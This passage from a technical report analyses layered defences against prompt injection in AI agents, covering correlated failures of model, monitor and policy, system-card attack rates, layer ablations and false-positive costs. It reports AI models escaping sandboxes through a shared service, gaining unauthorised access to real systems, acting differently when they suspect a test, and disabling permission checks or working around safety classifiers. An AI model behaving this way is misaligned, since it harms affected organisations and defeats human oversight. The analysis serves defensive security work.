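Suppose instead that attacks are either crude or subtle, and that the subtle ones are harder for the model to resist and for the monitor to detect. The figures for this example are invented.

| | Crude attacks | Subtle attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Model obeys | 2% | 22% | 4% |
| Monitor misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
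| Both fail | 0.1% | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| Both fail and the policy allows 10% of the rest | 0.01% | 1.21% | 0.13% |

The averages for the model and the monitor are the same as before, but three times as many attacks succeed. An attacker who notices that subtle attacks succeed more often will send only those. Subtle attacks succeed 1.21% of the time, about 30 times the first estimate, so 57 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

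The policy's 10% is misleading too, because fixed rules don't fail at random. If the rules permit an inflated payment to an approved supplier, they permit it every time. An attacker who asks for that payment only has to get past the model and the monitor, so each attempt has a 12.1% chance of success, and six attempts give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers may be able to get past a model and its guard without testing their attacks on the whole system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard got past the two working together.

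The tests of Anthropic's probes in section 7 give a rough idea of the second factor in practice. The probes missed about 30% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, and about 72% in computer use. Replacing the monitor's 10% miss rate with 72% raises the first estimate from 0.04% to 0.29%.

Dependence between the defences can also help the defender. In section 8, the agent ignored most of the attacks that some probes missed. But those attacks were static, and an attacker who searches for effective attacks will keep the rare ones that get past both the agent's own resistance and the probes.

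A low estimate is also hard to check. By the formula in section 2, a team would need about 7,500 attacks without a success to show that the rate is no higher than 0.04%. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, a result compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05%. He points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

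### Published results for complete products

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes two layers around the model: the probes on tool results (section 7) and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, uses both. According to the card, an attack would have to "defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both, but that doesn't mean their failure rates can be multiplied.

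The table collects results from several system cards. The tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Product and test | Run by | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Anthropic | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Anthropic | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Anthropic | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
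| Claude Fable 5.1, 37 mixed scenarios | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% | – |

In the browser test, the safeguards stopped about 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded, which is the best evidence that layers around a model can help a great deal. VentureBeat, which took these figures from the May card, adds that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments when the model ran with safeguards and without extended reasoning. For the model's successor, Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, up to about 2.3% of real scenarios could still be vulnerable.

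The safeguards look weaker when an attacker can keep trying. According to figures for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from the February card, an attacker with 200 tries usually succeeded even with the safeguards on. In a constrained coding environment, however, all 200 attempts failed without any safeguards. A company therefore needs results for the kind of work its agent does.

Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 stored attacks from its public competitions that had worked well across several models. The card's comparison leaves out models that people had attacked in the recent competitions, because attackers tailor their texts to the models they face. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 1.0% success rate is for attacks that were written against other models and could not adapt to Fable 5.1. Someone who spent time attacking Fable 5.1 itself would probably succeed more often.

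In this test, the injection safeguards were off, but the classifiers that block misuse stayed on. When one of those classifiers blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 runs with Fable 5.1, so switching models made no visible difference. Most of the successes after 15 attempts were in computer use, where the success rate was 4.1%.

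Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test.

The outside figures for Google and OpenAI also come from Gray Swan. In the September test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so the figures don't separate a model's own robustness from the effect of any safeguards.

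*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from an earlier edition of the test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's tests had shown GPT-5.6 improving on its predecessors (section 6), but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded almost as often within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the earlier GPT-5.5, for which the rate was 20.8%. Stored attacks and GPT-Red may exploit different weaknesses. If so, the training against GPT-Red carried over less than OpenAI's results suggest.

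OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered less than Anthropic's cards. According to VentureBeat, it reported only tests of known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services.

The same model's score can change between editions. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan's set of scenarios and attacks changed.

### Removing one layer at a time

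Comparing results with all safeguards on and all safeguards off doesn't show which safeguard was responsible for the difference. Anthropic went slightly further in an early test of its Chrome extension by comparing the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The test shows the effect of each version of the safeguards, but not of the individual layers within them.

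Two experiments from earlier sections come closer, because the researchers tested two defences both separately and together. In the Meta-SecAlign tests (section 5), repeating the user's request after each tool result cut successful attacks to 64% of their undefended number, and the training alone cut them to 10%. If the two had worked independently, using both would have given an attack success rate of about 1.5%, slightly lower than the measured 1.9%. Removing the training would therefore raise the success rate far more than no longer repeating the request, at least against these static attacks.

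In the FIDES tests (section 4), the policy checks stopped every attack even without FIDES's planner, but the agent then completed only 42% of its tasks, averaged over the four applications, compared with 50% with the planner. The planner added no security in this test, but it helped the agent complete more tasks under the strict policy, a benefit that a study measuring only attack success would have missed.

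A trained model, a monitor and a policy give eight combinations to test, because each can be present or absent. The attacker should adapt to each combination separately, since an attack developed against one layer will seldom beat all three, and one developed against the full system may be more complicated than a single layer requires.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incidents of 2026 show what can happen when some layers of defence are missing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

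*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which OpenAI had disabled some of its models' safeguards for internal training and evaluation, so safety depended heavily on isolation. Each run had its own sandbox with restricted network access, but the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service to reach the internet and to communicate between runs that should have been separate. While pursuing their evaluation tasks, they compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

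The boundary failed because it did not include the shared service. The harness blocked the agents' direct connections, but the service could make requests on their behalf. Failures were again correlated, this time within a single layer, because one weakness in the service affected every sandbox. The separate sandboxes therefore gave less protection than you would expect from their number.

The paper disputes the view that a capable enough agent will always find a way out of its sandbox. It argues that engineers can inspect explicit rules and tighten them without losing any earlier restriction. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. But this depends on the enforcing software working correctly, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Tighter rules don't fix unknown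 bugs, but they can reduce the amount of software an agent can reach.

No outsider had hijacked these agents, so the case is evidence about isolation and monitoring but not about how well the models resist injections. It is still relevant to the invoice agent, which would face the same kind of boundary if an attacker redirected it.

### Anthropic's incidents and what changed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review old transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Again, no outsider had redirected the models. Anthropic found the incidents in retrospect, which suggests that monitoring at the time had either missed them or not led anyone to recognise what had happened.

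By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also began requiring outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, a change it attributes to more capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's alignment tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents.

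Anthropic later tested models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

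A model can also weaken the other layers during ordinary work. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting sub-agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a permission check that an agent can switch off isn't an independent layer, even if it performs well in tests.

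### What the layers cost together

Extra layers multiply the attacker's difficulties, but their mistakes on harmless tasks add up. Suppose training makes the agent fail 1% of harmless tasks, the monitor stops 1% of the rest, and the policy then blocks 5%. The last figure is what Aljumaily and colleagues assumed for legitimate actions outside a policy. With the failure rates from the start of this section, 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless tasks would give these results:

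| Layer | Attacks stopped | Attacks remaining | Harmless tasks lost or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 9,600 | 400 | 100 |
| Monitor | 360 | 40 | 99 |
| Policy | 36 | 4 | 490 |

Together, the layers disrupt about 6.9% of harmless tasks. The policy stops only 36 attacks and blocks 490 legitimate tasks, but it is much more useful if the attacker sends only the subtle attacks from the earlier example. In that case, 1,210 attacks get past the model and the monitor, and the policy stops 1,089 of them. Much of a policy's value comes from cases where the estimates for the other layers are wrong.

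Staff would have to deal with the 589 tasks that the monitor and the policy held. At a minute each, this would take nearly ten hours per 10,000 tasks. The 100 tasks lost to training raise no alarm, so the company may learn of them only when a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice.

How much delay a defence adds depends mostly on its design. Training adds none and a probe adds very little, while CaMeL can add more than a minute per task (section 4). If a company runs several slow checks one after another, their delays add up.

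Checking with a large model also costs money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a million tool results of 2,000 tokens each would cost $16,000, not counting the model's answers. If a probe passed on only 2% of them, as in the cascade in section 7, the cost would fall to $320. A cheaper model would reduce both figures.

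Safeguards against misuse also interrupt work. In early testing across three products, Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and the company says the protection is as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. An accounts department that gets too many unnecessary blocks may switch a safeguard off, which removes one factor from the calculation.
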